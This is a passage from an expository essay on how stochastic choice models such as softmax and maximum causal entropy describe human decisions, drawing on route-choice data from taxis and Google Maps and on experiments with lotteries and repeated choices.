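The softmax rule can also describe a driver with incomplete information. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Matějka and McKay object that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why hidden payoffs should follow the Gumbel distribution. They derive a version of the rule without assuming any distribution of noise.

In their model, a person starts out unsure how good each option is and can study the options before choosing. Studying has a price. The cost is λ times the expected fall in the entropy of the person's beliefs, which is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions the person would need to ask. The person is free to choose what to find out and how precisely. The best strategy gives

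P(option i) = pᵢ exp(vᵢ / λ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(vⱼ / λ)

where vᵢ is the actual payoff of option i and λ plays the part of the temperature. The new element is pᵢ, the default probability of option i. It is how often the person would choose that option on average, over all the situations they consider possible before studying. (Policy compression, a theory of mental effort, leads to a similar formula.)

The defaults are all equal if swapping the options' names would leave the person's initial beliefs unchanged. This may be true of a newcomer looking at two unfamiliar roads. A local driver who knows that the motorway is usually better might have a default of 75% for it, and would then take it three times out of four even on mornings when the roads are equally good. If this driver takes each road half the time on some kind of morning, the river road must be better on those mornings, by log 3 or about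 1.10 when λ is 1. Under the standard model, an even split would mean that the roads are equally good.

Matějka and McKay's model, in which learning about the options takes effort, also predicts that a new option can make an old one more popular. This can happen because the new option makes it worthwhile to study the options. Hidden payoffs cannot produce this effect, because in any model where people maximise utility that varies at random, a new option can only take choices away from the old ones.

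For example, suppose the river road saves 5 minutes compared with the motorway when a drawbridge is down and loses 10 when it is up, and each happens half the time. If λ is 12 minutes, checking the bridge is not worthwhile, so the driver always takes the motorway. Then a ferry opens that saves 20 minutes compared with the motorway when the bridge is up but loses an hour when it is down. Checking the bridge is now worthwhile, and the driver usually takes the river road when it is down. The ferry therefore raises the river road's share of trips from zero to 54%.

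This is a good account of a single choice but not yet of a whole trip. Rawat and Rust point out that a person making a sequence of choices learns about the options along the way, so the state would have to include their changing beliefs about the rewards. The formula therefore supports a softmax rule at one junction, but does not by itself justify the soft values that connect one junction to the next.

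### A taste for randomness

Read literally, the model's entropy bonus means people enjoy being unpredictable. A driver who splits evenly between two equal roads gains 0.69 units of reward per trip, and would give up almost that much to avoid having to take the same road every day.

Rawat and Rust doubt this. They see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their policy when they could care only about the rewards it brings. Their doubt is consistent with the standard economic theory of risk, in which a coin toss between two options is worth the average of their values, which is never more than the value of the better one.

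But some people do randomise on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had 80 students choose between pairs of lotteries and paid them for one round drawn at random. When a pair came back unannounced among other questions, 90% of the students changed their answer at least once. They then asked the same question three times in a row, telling the students in advance, and 71% still gave different answers at least once. In some rounds the students could also pay about 5 cents to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did so at least once. Of those who had switched between consecutive repeats, 79% later said they had done it deliberately, often to hedge.

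The behaviour also occurs outside laboratory experiments with small bets. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes a German university admissions system in which students submit several rankings of universities at once and only one, drawn at random, counts. Although the students had no strategic reason to vary their rankings, 14% submitted inconsistent ones.

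This is good evidence that some randomness is deliberate, but the pattern does not look like a taste for entropy. In one of the 2015 questions, one option paid 98 tokens for certain and the other 103, and no student switched. In another, the lotteries' average payoffs differed by 7.25 tokens, but each had its own attraction, and 48% switched between consecutive repeats. If people valued unpredictability for its own sake, they should have switched more in the first question, where switching meant giving up fewer tokens.

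Hedging explains the difference better. Someone unsure how much risk to accept may judge each lottery by the most pessimistic of several standards, and a mixture of two lotteries can avoid doing very badly by any of them. Mixing has no appeal when one option is plainly better. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated the basic result and found that people randomised when salient features of the lotteries conflicted, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes. Task difficulty did not explain the randomising. Agranov and Ortoleva's overview mentions early results in which people who liked to randomise over gains disliked doing so over losses. This matters for the driver, whose rewards are mostly minutes and tolls lost, because the model's entropy bonus is the same for gains and losses.

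A few people may have a more general taste for randomising. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen asked people to make the same choice twenty times at once, and a sizeable fraction randomised in every type of task, including those where one option was better regardless of a person's attitude to risk. Confusion probably explains part of this. When people instead made the choices one at a time and learned after each whether it counted, they randomised much less in tasks with a clearly better option, though not in the others.

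*Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a taste for randomness. In its experiment, 900 people could mix two lotteries in any proportion. They then chose between their mixture and one of the original lotteries, and could again mix the two. Someone who preferred the mixture should put all the weight on it. Someone who had mixed 70 to 30 because they mostly preferred the first lottery should lean towards that lottery when it is offered again. Among people's genuine mixtures, fewer than 15% fitted a preference for mixing and about 75% fitted a noisy preference for one lottery. The second pattern is easier to fit by accident, but it was still more common than random answers would produce, while the first was less common.

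It therefore seems that only some people randomise deliberately, and mostly when the choice is hard. That does not justify adding the same entropy bonus at every junction.

### What could count against each reading

Changing the driver's situation can distinguish between interpretations of the randomness that fit the same choices. Suppose the driver takes each of two roads half the time, and an app either picks the road by coin toss or gives a free, accurate report on both roads.

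| Reading | A coin picks the road | A free report on both roads |
|---|---|---|
| Observer's caution | No prediction | No prediction |
| Hidden payoffs | The driver loses 0.69 per trip | No change, since the driver already knows what matters |
| Costly information | The driver loses whatever studying the roads was worth | The driver always takes the better road |
| Taste for randomness | The driver loses nothing | The driver keeps mixing equally good roads |

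Hidden payoffs do not easily explain why people are willing to pay for a coin flip, because a driver with a reason to prefer one road has no use for it. A modeller could give the coin a hidden payoff too. Switching choices between consecutive repeats is also hard to explain this way. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that new hidden payoffs could arrive with each repeat, but it is hard to believe that the students had a new reason every few seconds while the screen stayed the same. If adding a new road made an old one more popular, that would be more decisive evidence against hidden payoffs, since no distribution of them allows it.

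The consecutive repeats also count against the costly-information explanation, because a student who has already studied a question has learned nothing new by the time it comes back. Matějka and McKay's formula can be tested more directly, without knowing anyone's payoffs. If two buttons both give a mug in one situation and both give a pen in another, people should divide their choices between the buttons in the same proportion in both situations.

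No behaviour could refute the forecasting theorem, but a critic can show that its conditions fail, for example because the observer has the wrong transition probabilities, or that its forecast is more cautious than necessary. If records from other drivers show that people who avoid tolls nearly always take the river road, a forecaster who uses those records will usually beat the even split.

Choice data alone cannot show whether the model's randomness reflects the observer's caution or hidden payoffs. With the same features and weights, both interpretations assign the same probability to any given record of choices, so they score the same on every measure of fit. The model's success with the Pittsburgh taxi drivers therefore supports both equally.

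Experiments that change people's circumstances can help with part of the question. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which economists fitted a model to a control group and accurately predicted how a treatment group would respond. The forecasting theorem gives no reason to expect this accuracy, so it supports treating the estimated weights as something people want. It does not show that the remaining randomness comes from hidden payoffs, since people who had the same wants but made errors might respond the same way. To test for hidden payoffs, an observer could stop the driver just after each choice and offer money to take the other road. An indifferent driver would accept almost any amount, while a driver with hidden payoffs would want compensation worth 1.39 on average.

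## Route choice and the problem of overlapping options

Researchers can rarely pay drivers to change roads, so most of the evidence about maximum causal entropy comes from records of ordinary trips, where the model has had its greatest success. Route choice also shows one of the model's oldest problems. Its predictions depend on how many options lie in each direction, even when some of them are almost the same.

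### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

For their 2008 study, Ziebart and colleagues gave GPS loggers to 25 taxi drivers for 12 weeks and recorded more than 3,000 hours of driving. They fitted the GPS traces to a map of over 300,000 road segments, split the traces into about 13,000 trips, and discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too full of loops. The reward had 22 features, which counted the miles on each kind of road and the number of turns of each kind.

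The models rank in the same order on a stricter measure than average overlap, the percentage of test trips on which the predicted route shared at least 90% of its distance with the real one. Maximum entropy scored 53.0%, the Boltzmann-rational model 50.4%, maximum margin planning 46.6% and the fastest route 43.1%.

In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues added the time of day, the day of the week, traffic reports and a separate number for each road segment, and trained the model on 80% of the trips instead of 20%. The share of close matches rose to 61.0%. They also predicted the next turn at 55,725 junctions, given the driver's destination. Random guessing was right 46.4% of the time, and the best method based on past turn frequencies was right 86.2%. The maximum entropy model reached 91.0% without the time and traffic data, and 93.2% with it.

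That last gain suggests that some of the apparent randomness had reasons behind it. The same paper includes a small survey of 21 students, who chose among seven routes between two familiar places in six situations, such as rush hour, midnight and after snow. Fifteen of them changed route with the situation. A record of their trips that left out the hour and the weather would make them look inconsistent. The students also disagreed with each other, since no route was the favourite of more than eight of them in any situation. The researchers fitted one set of weights to all 25 taxi drivers, and a model fitted to a group in this way treats disagreement between people as randomness within each person, even if each person is perfectly consistent.

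### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, fitted rewards to 110 million trips and tested them on another 10 million from the same two weeks. The average car trip was 9.7 km long and crossed about 100 road segments. Their largest reward model has 360 million parameters.

The paper compares the learned reward with a hand-tuned formula that adds penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads to the travel time. Worldwide, the learned reward's best route exactly matched the traveller's on 49.6% of car trips, against 42.8% for the formula and 38.9% for the fastest route. That is a relative improvement of about 16% over the formula. For mopeds and scooters the improvement was 24%, but only in a smaller set of test cities, because worldwide data did not exist. The paper describes these gains as better "route quality",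 meaning closer agreement with the routes travellers took.

Results from the test cities also show how much of the accuracy comes from the model of behaviour. The table gives the share of car trips that each method matched exactly, first when the reward is a weighted sum of features, and then when it is a neural network plus a separate number for every turn on the map.

| Model of behaviour | Weighted features | Network plus a number for every turn |
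|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Maximum entropy for ten steps, then the best route | 45.5% | 50.3% |

Among the three models that allow for randomness, switching models changes accuracy by less than half a percentage point, while using the richer reward adds between four and five points to each. Even maximum margin planning, which has no random choice, reaches 48.5% with its best reward. Matching half of all trips is therefore good evidence that the rewards contain useful information about roads, but weak evidence that people choose by the softmax rule, and even weaker evidence that they plan with soft values.

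Maximum entropy also does not keep the advantage in log probability that it had in Pittsburgh. With weighted features, the average penalty per car trip was 4.44 for maximum entropy and 3.93 for the Boltzmann-rational model (lower is better). With the richest reward, maximum entropy was slightly ahead for cars (2.89 against 2.97) but behind for mopeds and scooters (2.92 against 2.69).

The model in the last row uses soft values for the next ten road segments and assumes that the driver takes the best route from there on. It trained 70% faster than ordinary maximum entropy and matched slightly more car trips, although the 0.2-point difference could be chance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which studies planning depth in other tasks, summarizes this result as predicting at least as well as an infinite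 horizon. The model still plans all the way to the destination, so the result does not mean that drivers look only ten segments ahead. The model leaves out the bonus for having several routes to choose from later in the trip, and its predictions were no worse without it.

None of these results shows that the fitted reward represents what travellers want. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that nobody ever closes. Drivers used the road anyway, so the fitted reward gave the gated stretch a large positive value. This corrected the prediction, but it doesn't mean that drivers like the gate. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learned rewards will not reflect true preferences, despite their efforts to remove poor routes from the data. The trips also come from people who had the app's navigation switched on. Many of them were probably following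 its suggestions, so a reward fitted to their trips partly reflects those suggestions.

A model with a separate number for every turn can reproduce a driver's past choices and still fail when a bridge closes, as Rawat and Rust's example did. The Google model is less prone to this failure because its reward also includes travel time. But its test used the same roads in the same fortnight, so we can't tell from it how the model would perform after such a change. Rewards from one region predicted less well in others. Barnes and colleagues attribute the drop to local preferences, but rewards that had absorbed local map errors would also predict less well elsewhere.

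### Why driving suits the model

The Pittsburgh drivers had driven taxis for a median of nine years and had all lived in the area for at least 15, so they knew its roads well. The outcome of a turn is certain. The record shows where each trip ended, so the researcher does not have to guess the goal. Drivers make similar choices often and soon learn how long each route takes. The costs of a trip add up segment by segment, as in the model.

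The features are informative too. Ziebart and colleagues cite an earlier study of 102 drivers in which only 35% of 2,517 trips followed the route that a commercial planner calculated to be fastest, so travel time alone would not have been enough. But digital maps also record much of what else matters to drivers, including road types, speeds and turns. Someone new to a city or a job meets few of these conditions, so the model's success with taxi drivers is little evidence of how well it would describe newcomers.

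### Red buses and blue buses

Under Luce's axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. Econometricians call this the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The softmax rule satisfies it, so adding an option reduces the probability of every existing option by the same proportion.

In the standard counterexample, a commuter drives to work half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then paints half its buses blue, but the commuter does not care about colour. Luce's axiom requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay at 1 to 1, and the blue bus is exactly as good as the red one, so each of the three gets a probability of 1/3. The car's predicted share falls from 50% to 33%, though one would expect the commuter to keep driving half the time and divide the other half between the colours. The economist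 Gerard Debreu raised this problem with duplicates in 1960, a year after Luce published the axiom.

When choices come in sequence, the same problem appears in the soft values. If the commuter first chooses between the car and the bus stop, and then between the two bus colours, the second colour adds the usual 0.69 to the soft value of the bus stop. If each minute of travel lowers the reward by 0.1, this has the same effect as making the bus about seven minutes faster. A commuter who likes the bus and the car equally, and still drives half the time, then appears to like the bus less than the car.

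Many routes share most of their length without being identical. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider two routes that differ only in a short stretch near the end, and a third that shares nothing with them. As the stretch shrinks to nothing, the first two effectively become one route, so the third should get a probability of 1/2. The maximum causal entropy model gives it 1/3 however short the stretch is.

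In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues argued for giving equal routes equal probabilities, using a three-route network that transport researchers also draw. Equal probabilities are reasonable if the two routes that start together separate early and pass through different neighbourhoods, but not if they separate a hundred metres from the office. The network of junctions is the same in both cases, and the model takes only the network and the rewards as input. The Boltzmann-rational model gets the second case right on the way to work but wrong on the way home, because the driver then starts with a choice of three routes.

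The bonus for extra options can stop the model's driver from arriving. Suppose a driver outside the office can either park or first circle the block, clockwise or anticlockwise, as many times as they like. If each lap has a reward of −1, the routes with one more lap together have 2 × e⁻¹ = 0.74 times the weight of those with one fewer, and the driver parks straight away only 26% of the time. If the reward is −0.5, the factor is 2 × e⁻⁰·⁵ = 1.21. The total weight then grows with each extra lap, so the sum over all routes is infinite and the driver circles forever. Barnes and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. They ran into the problem while training on real roads whenever rewards came close to zero, and controlled it by choosing starting values and learning rates carefully. The Boltzmann-rational model and the ten-step model do not have this problem.

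The Pittsburgh weights may partly reflect the same effect. Besides the weights for miles and turns, Ziebart and colleagues estimated a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which makes routes through many short streets less likely. Drivers may well dislike such routes, but a dense street grid also offers far more routes than a motorway does, so the penalty might be needed to cancel the model's bonus for having many options, however drivers feel about short streets.

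### An experiment with drawn routes

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of similar options directly in *LESS is More*. They recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. Each participant saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and several routes drawn from a start to a goal. They had to choose a short route that avoided the obstacle.

In the control condition, there were two good routes, one to the left of the obstacle and one to the right, and 47.5% of people chose the left. The 37 people in the test condition saw the same two routes plus two more on the right, each with the same length and number of turns as the original right-hand route. We can calculate the predicted share for the left route from the control result, without knowing what people like about the routes. A 47.5% share in the control condition means the left route has 0.90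 times the weight of the right one. With three routes on the right, the left route's predicted share is 0.90 / (0.90 + 3), or 23%.

Bobu and colleagues call the model behind this prediction the Boltzmann model. It applies the softmax rule to whole routes, so it agrees with the maximum causal entropy model on a grid where every move succeeds. Their alternative divides each route's weight by a measure of how many similar routes surround it. The three routes on the right then count as one, and the prediction stays at 47.5%.

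41% of people chose the left. This differs significantly from 23% but not from 47.5%, so extra routes attracted far fewer people than the softmax rule predicts, and perhaps none. Neither model predicted how people would divide among the three routes on the right, where one was more popular than the other two.

The result is less certain than the gap between 41% and 23% makes it look. The 41% comes from about 15 of 37 people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 26% to 56%. The 47.5% is also an estimate, from 40 people. If the true share in the control condition were 60%, which those data allow, the softmax rule would predict 33% in the test condition, and 41% would be unremarkable. Participants also chose from a handful of finished drawings, with nothing at stake and all the options in view, whereas a driver builds a route turn by turn and may not know that some options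 exist. The experiment is good evidence that people do not treat three similar drawings as three separate reasons to go right, but it doesn't show how strongly extra routes attract people on real roads.

Bobu and colleagues also simulated reward inference. When the demonstrator discounted similar routes, inference that ignored similarity was less accurate. The softmax rule gives a low probability, under any reward, to a demonstration that resembles many other possible routes. Inference based on this rule therefore extracts too little information from such a demonstration, and too much from an unusual one with few similar alternatives. When the demonstrator followed the softmax rule instead, correcting for similarity made inference worse, so the correction helps only if people behave as it assumes.

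The effect also appeared when 12 people guided a robot arm by hand to show it how to carry a coffee mug. An arm can follow infinitely many paths, so the researchers compared each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. When the samples were small, the preferences they inferred from the same demonstration using the softmax rule varied noticeably with the alternatives sampled. The correction reduced this variation in two of the three tasks. But when the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the corrected inferences varied more than the uncorrected ones. They had no record of what each participant wanted, so they could measure how consistent the inferences were but not whether they were accurate.

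### Correcting for overlap

To divide by similarity, the analyst has to choose a measure of it. Two roads may look alike to an analyst who records only length and turns, but quite different to a driver who knows that one floods. That measure is part of the model of behaviour, and a poor one can distort the inferred reward.

Transport researchers first tried a simpler remedy, giving each road an extra feature that measures its overlap with other routes. *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis* (Mai, Frejinger and Fosgerau, 2015) points out that the model still has the independence of irrelevant alternatives property unless the analyst recalculates the feature whenever travel times change. Adding the feature also puts a statistical correction inside the reward, where it looks like something the driver cares about.

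Their nested recursive logit model gives each road its own temperature, μ, for the choice at its end. At the fork with one route on the left and two equally good ones on the right, the soft value of the right turn is now μ × 0.69. The driver turns right 67% of the time if μ is 1, 59% if μ is 0.5, and close to 50% as μ approaches zero. A low μ makes sense if the randomness comes from hidden payoffs, because two routes that separate only at the very end share almost all their traffic and scenery, so their hidden payoffs differ little.

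The nested model also predicts a different response to a road closure. In one example, two groups of three routes lead to the destination. If the most popular route closes, the other two in its group become 151% more likely to be chosen, while the three in the other group become only 93% more likely. Under the softmax rule, the probabilities of all five would rise by the same proportion. On a real road network, the nested model fitted drivers' choices significantly better than the version with a single temperature and predicted better in cross-validation.

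The soft values take much longer to compute with many temperatures than with one, because the equations are no longer linear. The model also cannot fit some behaviour, because μ controls both the bonus for extra options and how precisely people choose between them. If one of two nearly identical routes is better by 0.2, a driver takes it 55% of the time when μ is 1 but 88% of the time when μ is 0.1. Neither value fits people who ignore duplicates and also choose carelessly between them.

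Mai, Chan and Jaillet derive the same equations from maximum causal entropy by multiplying the entropy at each state by its own weight, which serves as μ. This extends the correction to problems where actions have uncertain outcomes. It also preserves a worst-case guarantee for the forecaster, though for a penalty that counts surprises at some junctions more than at others. On a held-out fifth of 1,832 taxi trips, their model's most likely route overlapped the real one by 89.3% on average, against 87.6% for the standard model. The share of trips with an overlap of at least 90% rose from 63.5% to 67.1%.

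They also checked whether the models recovered the true reward, which is impossible with real drivers. A program moved optimally through a small grid in which every square except the goal had the same negative reward. The standard model gave some of those squares a reward close to the goal's. The generalised model's rewards were more uniform, though it still misjudged five squares. The additional weights can therefore improve the estimated reward as well as predictions, at least for a demonstrator that does not choose like a person. However, the generalised model requires estimating a second function alongside the reward. A low weight at a junction might mean that its routes overlap or that drivers find the choice there easy, and it may be impossible to tell which from the data.

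*Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) adjusts for the number of options instead of their similarity. Its model subtracts κ log n from the value of reaching a choice among n options. When κ is 0, this is the standard model, in which people always want more options. When κ is 1, the penalty cancels the bonus for having several equally good options, so the driver at the fork turns right half the time. People then prefer not to have options that are worse than average, as they might if they feared choosing them by accident. When κ is higher, people want a new option only if it is clearly better than the rest.

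The model also predicts when people prefer to make decisions, which could help to measure κ. If κ is 0, people enjoy having choices to make and prefer to decide early, but if κ is 1 or more, they find decisions a burden and put them off. Fudenberg and Strzalecki argue that, to the extent that people typically put decisions off, there is reason to allow for a positive κ.

Unlike the nested model, this one can remove the bonus without making people more precise. But its penalty depends only on the number of options, not on how similar they are, so adding a blue bus incurs the same penalty as adding a tram line. Also, no single value of κ can describe a driver who cares only about rewards and expects to make mistakes. For that driver, two equally good roads are worth no more than one, which requires a κ of 1. At a junction between a good road and a dead end worth −2, the driver expects to lose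 0.24 through mistakes, which requires a κ of about 0.53. If κ were 1, the driver in the model would avoid the junction more than the risk of a mistake justifies.

Fudenberg and Strzalecki also leave the rule for a single choice unchanged. A commuter who values a car, a red bus and a blue bus equally, and chooses among all three at once, still takes each a third of the time, because the odds between any two options in the same set depend only on the difference in their values.

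## Whether people's errors depend on value differences alone

The maximum causal entropy model assumes that errors depend only on value differences, at a single temperature, and that they are independent from one step to the next. Route records are a poor test of these assumptions, because nobody knows how much better one road was for the driver. Experiments can test them better, because experimenters can offer the same person the same choice twice.

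### Offering the same choice twice

In 1951, Mosteller and Nogee offered people bets on poker dice. A person could decline, or play and win a fixed sum for beating a given hand but lose a fixed sum otherwise. People sometimes answered the same bet differently, and they did so more often when playing and declining had similar expected values (average payoffs). *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes this experiment and a later review of studies on pairs of gambles with similar expected values. In those studies, people reversed their choice about 25% of the time when the same pair came up again.

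People sometimes choose differently when they face the same choice again. This fits the softmax rule, and learning or drifting tastes do not fully explain it. In one analysis, people moved towards safer gambles as the choices were repeated, but more than 14% of repeats were still inconsistent after allowing for this drift. Another study found substantial inconsistency even between the 11th and 12th repetitions.

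To compare reversal rates with the model, suppose a person faces the same pair of gambles twice and picks the first gamble with probability p each time, independently. The two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so a reversal rate of 25% implies that the person picks their favourite 85% of the time. At temperature 1, the model's value gap between the gambles equals the logarithm of the odds, which is about 1.8. This conversion is rough, since it treats all people and all pairs alike. Two options of equal value would produce reversals half the time, so most of these people did have a preference. People care about risk, which can differ between gambles with the same average payoff.

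### When one gamble is better in every respect

A gamble with a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10 *dominates* one with a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10, because it gives a better chance of the large prize and the same chance of winning something. Sanborn and colleagues cite two experiments in which people reversed only 2.39% and 5.48% of such choices when offered the same pair again. These rates correspond to log-odds of about 4.4 and 3.5, against 1.8 for ordinary pairs.

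With a single temperature, the softmax rule can explain this only if the value gaps were at least twice as large in the dominance pairs. They might have been, so a fair test needs pairs with matched gaps. Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues give a partial one in *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (2010), using data from an earlier experiment by Loomes and Sugden. In that experiment, 92 people made 45 choices twice each. In the 40 pairs without dominance, they reversed 18.4% of their choices. In the five pairs with dominance, they picked the worse gamble only 13 times out of 920. The differences in expected value were mostly smaller in the dominance pairs, so the softmax rule would lead one to expect more mistakes there, not fewer. (The 2.39% figure probably comes from the same experiment, since 11 reversals in 460 repeated pairs is exactly 2.39%, so the two results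 should not count as separate evidence.)

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) provides a closer match. Participants chose between phone plans with two to four kinds of fee, on behalf of a customer with a known budget and data use. The better plan was the cheaper one, so the researchers knew the exact value gap in every choice. Participants reversed about 5% of their choices when one plan was better or nearly better on every fee, and more than four times as many when the plans involved the hardest trade-offs. Controlling for the value gap left this relationship unchanged. The same pattern appeared in choices between gambles, where reversals rose from 16% to nearly 30%, and in choices between payments at different dates. For gambles and dated payments, the researchers had to estimate how much people valued each option.

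This is strong evidence against the claim that noise depends only on value differences. Shubatt and Yang propose that it depends on the value gap relative to how much the options differ, feature by feature:

ratio = |V(x) − V(y)| / Σₖ |θₖ (fₖ(x) − fₖ(y))|

The numerator is the overall value gap between options x and y. The denominator is the sum of the gaps on each feature k, regardless of which option each gap favours. Suppose a driver considers a toll as bad as 10 extra minutes of driving. If two free roads take 20 and 25 minutes, the value gap and the sum of the feature gaps are both 5 minutes, so the ratio is 1, the highest possible. If a toll road is 15 minutes faster than a free road, it is better by the same 5 minutes, but the feature gaps add up to 15 + 10 = 25, so the ratio is 0.2. The softmax rule predicts the same number of mistakes in both cases, while Shubatt and Yang's rule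 predicts far more in the second.

The rule also predicts that doubling every difference between two roads won't change how often people make mistakes. Under the softmax rule, doubling the differences doubles the log-odds of choosing the better road, which makes mistakes rarer. Despite this strong prediction, the rule fits well overall. For gambles, it explained 72% of the variation in choice rates between problems, while cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of how people treat risk, explained 59% when combined with softmax noise. For delayed payments, the rule explained 89%, and the best rival with softmax noise explained 79%. The advantage almost disappeared for phone plans, at 36% against 34%.

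Dominance makes a choice easy only if people notice it. In *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998) offered people a choice between two gambles. The first had a 2% chance of $6, a 3% chance of $8 and a 95% chance of $99. The second had a 5% chance of $6, a 3% chance of $91 and a 92% chance of $99. Most people preferred the second, although it is worse. The softmax rule cannot explain this at any temperature if people value gambles correctly, because it always has people choosing the better option more than half the time.

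### Preferences that vary from moment to moment

People may rarely make visible mistakes because the noise affects what they want at the time, rather than how much value they see in each option separately. In a *random-preference model*, a person has a range of slightly different preferences, and one of them applies to each choice. On some mornings the driver is in a hurry, and on others they care more about money. They always prefer a free 20-minute road to a free 25-minute one, but whether they pay a toll to save 15 minutes varies from morning to morning.

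McFadden's hidden payoffs also vary from one occasion to the next, but they vary independently for each option, so people can choose a dominated option if its hidden payoff happens to be high enough. Loomes and colleagues illustrate this with two gambles that each offer a 50% chance of €20. If the €20 isn't won, one gamble pays nothing and the other pays five cents. Under independent noise, people should choose the worse gamble almost half the time, because five cents is a tiny difference in value, whereas under random preferences they should never choose it.

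Their own experiment tested the two accounts without using dominance. They showed people the same gambles repeatedly and asked either what sure sum or what chance of winning €120 would be as good as the gamble. If noise attaches to each gamble separately, a gamble that gets more scattered sums should also get more scattered chances. If a person's attitude to risk varies instead, a risky gamble should get more scattered sums but less scattered chances than a safer one. When people are more willing to take risks, the risky gamble is worth much more to them in sure money, but a chance of winning €120 also becomes more attractive, so the chance they name changes little.

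The results favoured random preferences. People also showed systematic cycles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Loomes and colleagues argue that no account of noise can explain these cycles, which are a problem for any model that gives each option a single underlying value.

Loomes and Sugden (1998) report in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice* that people violate dominance less often than independent noise predicts, but random preferences cannot account for the few violations that occur because they predict none. Adding an occasional lapse to random preferences accounts for these few violations, but not for the majority who chose the worse gamble in Birnbaum and Navarrete's example.

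### More caution, more risk

Independent noise causes a different problem when a researcher measures how cautious someone is. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) considers a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. A common formula gives m dollars a utility of m^(1−ω) / (1 − ω), or log m when ω = 1, where ω measures risk aversion. A person with ω = 0 cares only about the average payoff, which is $6.90 for the gamble. When ω is above about 0.19, the sure $5 has the higher expected utility.

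A more risk-averse person should choose the gamble less often. Under the softmax rule, the probability of choosing it falls at first but rises again once risk aversion exceeds about 0.75. The table gives the predicted chance of taking the gamble at temperature 1, and the chance if noise of the same size affects risk aversion instead.

| Risk aversion | Noise added to utilities | Noise added to risk aversion |
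|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.19 | 49% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 36% |
| 2 | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 44% | 1% |

The reversal happens because the formula shrinks all the utilities as risk aversion increases. The utility of the sure $5 is higher by 1.27 when risk aversion is 0.75, but by only 0.22 when it is 5. The noise stays the same size, so it has more effect when the gap is smaller, and a very cautious person seems to choose almost at random.

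Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this happens for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier and neither dominates. The result holds for this formula and another common one, and for any noise drawn independently from the same distribution, not just the kind behind the softmax rule. Rescaling the utilities for each pair, as the economist Nathaniel Wilcox proposed, solves the problem for some gambles but not for those with more than three outcomes. Adding the noise to risk aversion always solves it. This gives a random-preference model, in which each choice follows from a slightly different but coherent attitude to risk.

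Estimates based on the softmax rule can therefore be ambiguous. In the example, someone who takes the gamble a third of the time could have a risk aversion of about 0.3 or of 2. The estimates also tend to make cautious people look less cautious than they are. In data from 253 people, Apesteguia and Ballester estimated an average risk aversion of 0.66 with noise in the utilities and 0.75 with noise in risk aversion. For the most cautious people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The same anomaly can affect estimates of impatience, but in these data the two methods gave almost the same figures, 0.27 and 0.26.

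The standard maximum causal entropy model avoids the anomaly at a single choice because its reward is a weighted sum of features, so making the toll weight more negative always lowers the chance of taking the toll road. But this form of reward assumes that people are indifferent to risk. A researcher who wants to allow for caution, such as a driver's dislike of roads that might be jammed, has to make the reward nonlinear and may then run into the anomaly.

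### Noise in the calculation

Changing tastes cannot fully explain the phone-plan results. The participants were choosing for someone else, and only the total cost mattered, so they probably made mistakes when weighing one fee against another. This is *computational noise*, randomness in the calculations that lead to a choice.

In an experiment that Sanborn and colleagues review, Drugowitsch and colleagues (2016) showed people a series of striped patches. The tilt of each patch was a clue to which of several answers was correct, and people had to combine the clues. Noise could enter when they saw each patch, when they updated the evidence after it, or when they chose an answer at the end. Noise in the updating accumulates as more clues arrive, so its effect depends on the length of the series in a way that noise in the final choice does not. When the researchers compared models, noise in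 the updating explained almost all of the shortfall from perfect inference.

A consistently mistaken method could also cause a shortfall. To distinguish this from random noise, the researchers showed people the same series again. A mistaken method would lead to the same wrong answer both times, while random noise often would not. They attributed about two thirds of the deviation from optimal inference to random variation. In *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, Stengård and van den Berg (2019) found a similar amount of computational imprecision when people searched for a target in an image with unlimited time. They warn against taking poor performance as proof that people use crude rules of thumb, since people may follow the right strategy imprecisely.

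That helps inverse reinforcement learning, because people who make many mistakes may still be pursuing the reward the researcher wants to find. But it is a problem for the single temperature. If each stage of a calculation adds the same amount of independent noise, the typical error grows with the square root of the number of stages. Comparing two unfamiliar routes of 16 segments each would then be four times as noisy as comparing two single segments, even if the value gap were the same. A taxi driver who already knows how long each route takes might not need this calculation. Sanborn and colleagues also report that people choose less predictably while doing another mental task.

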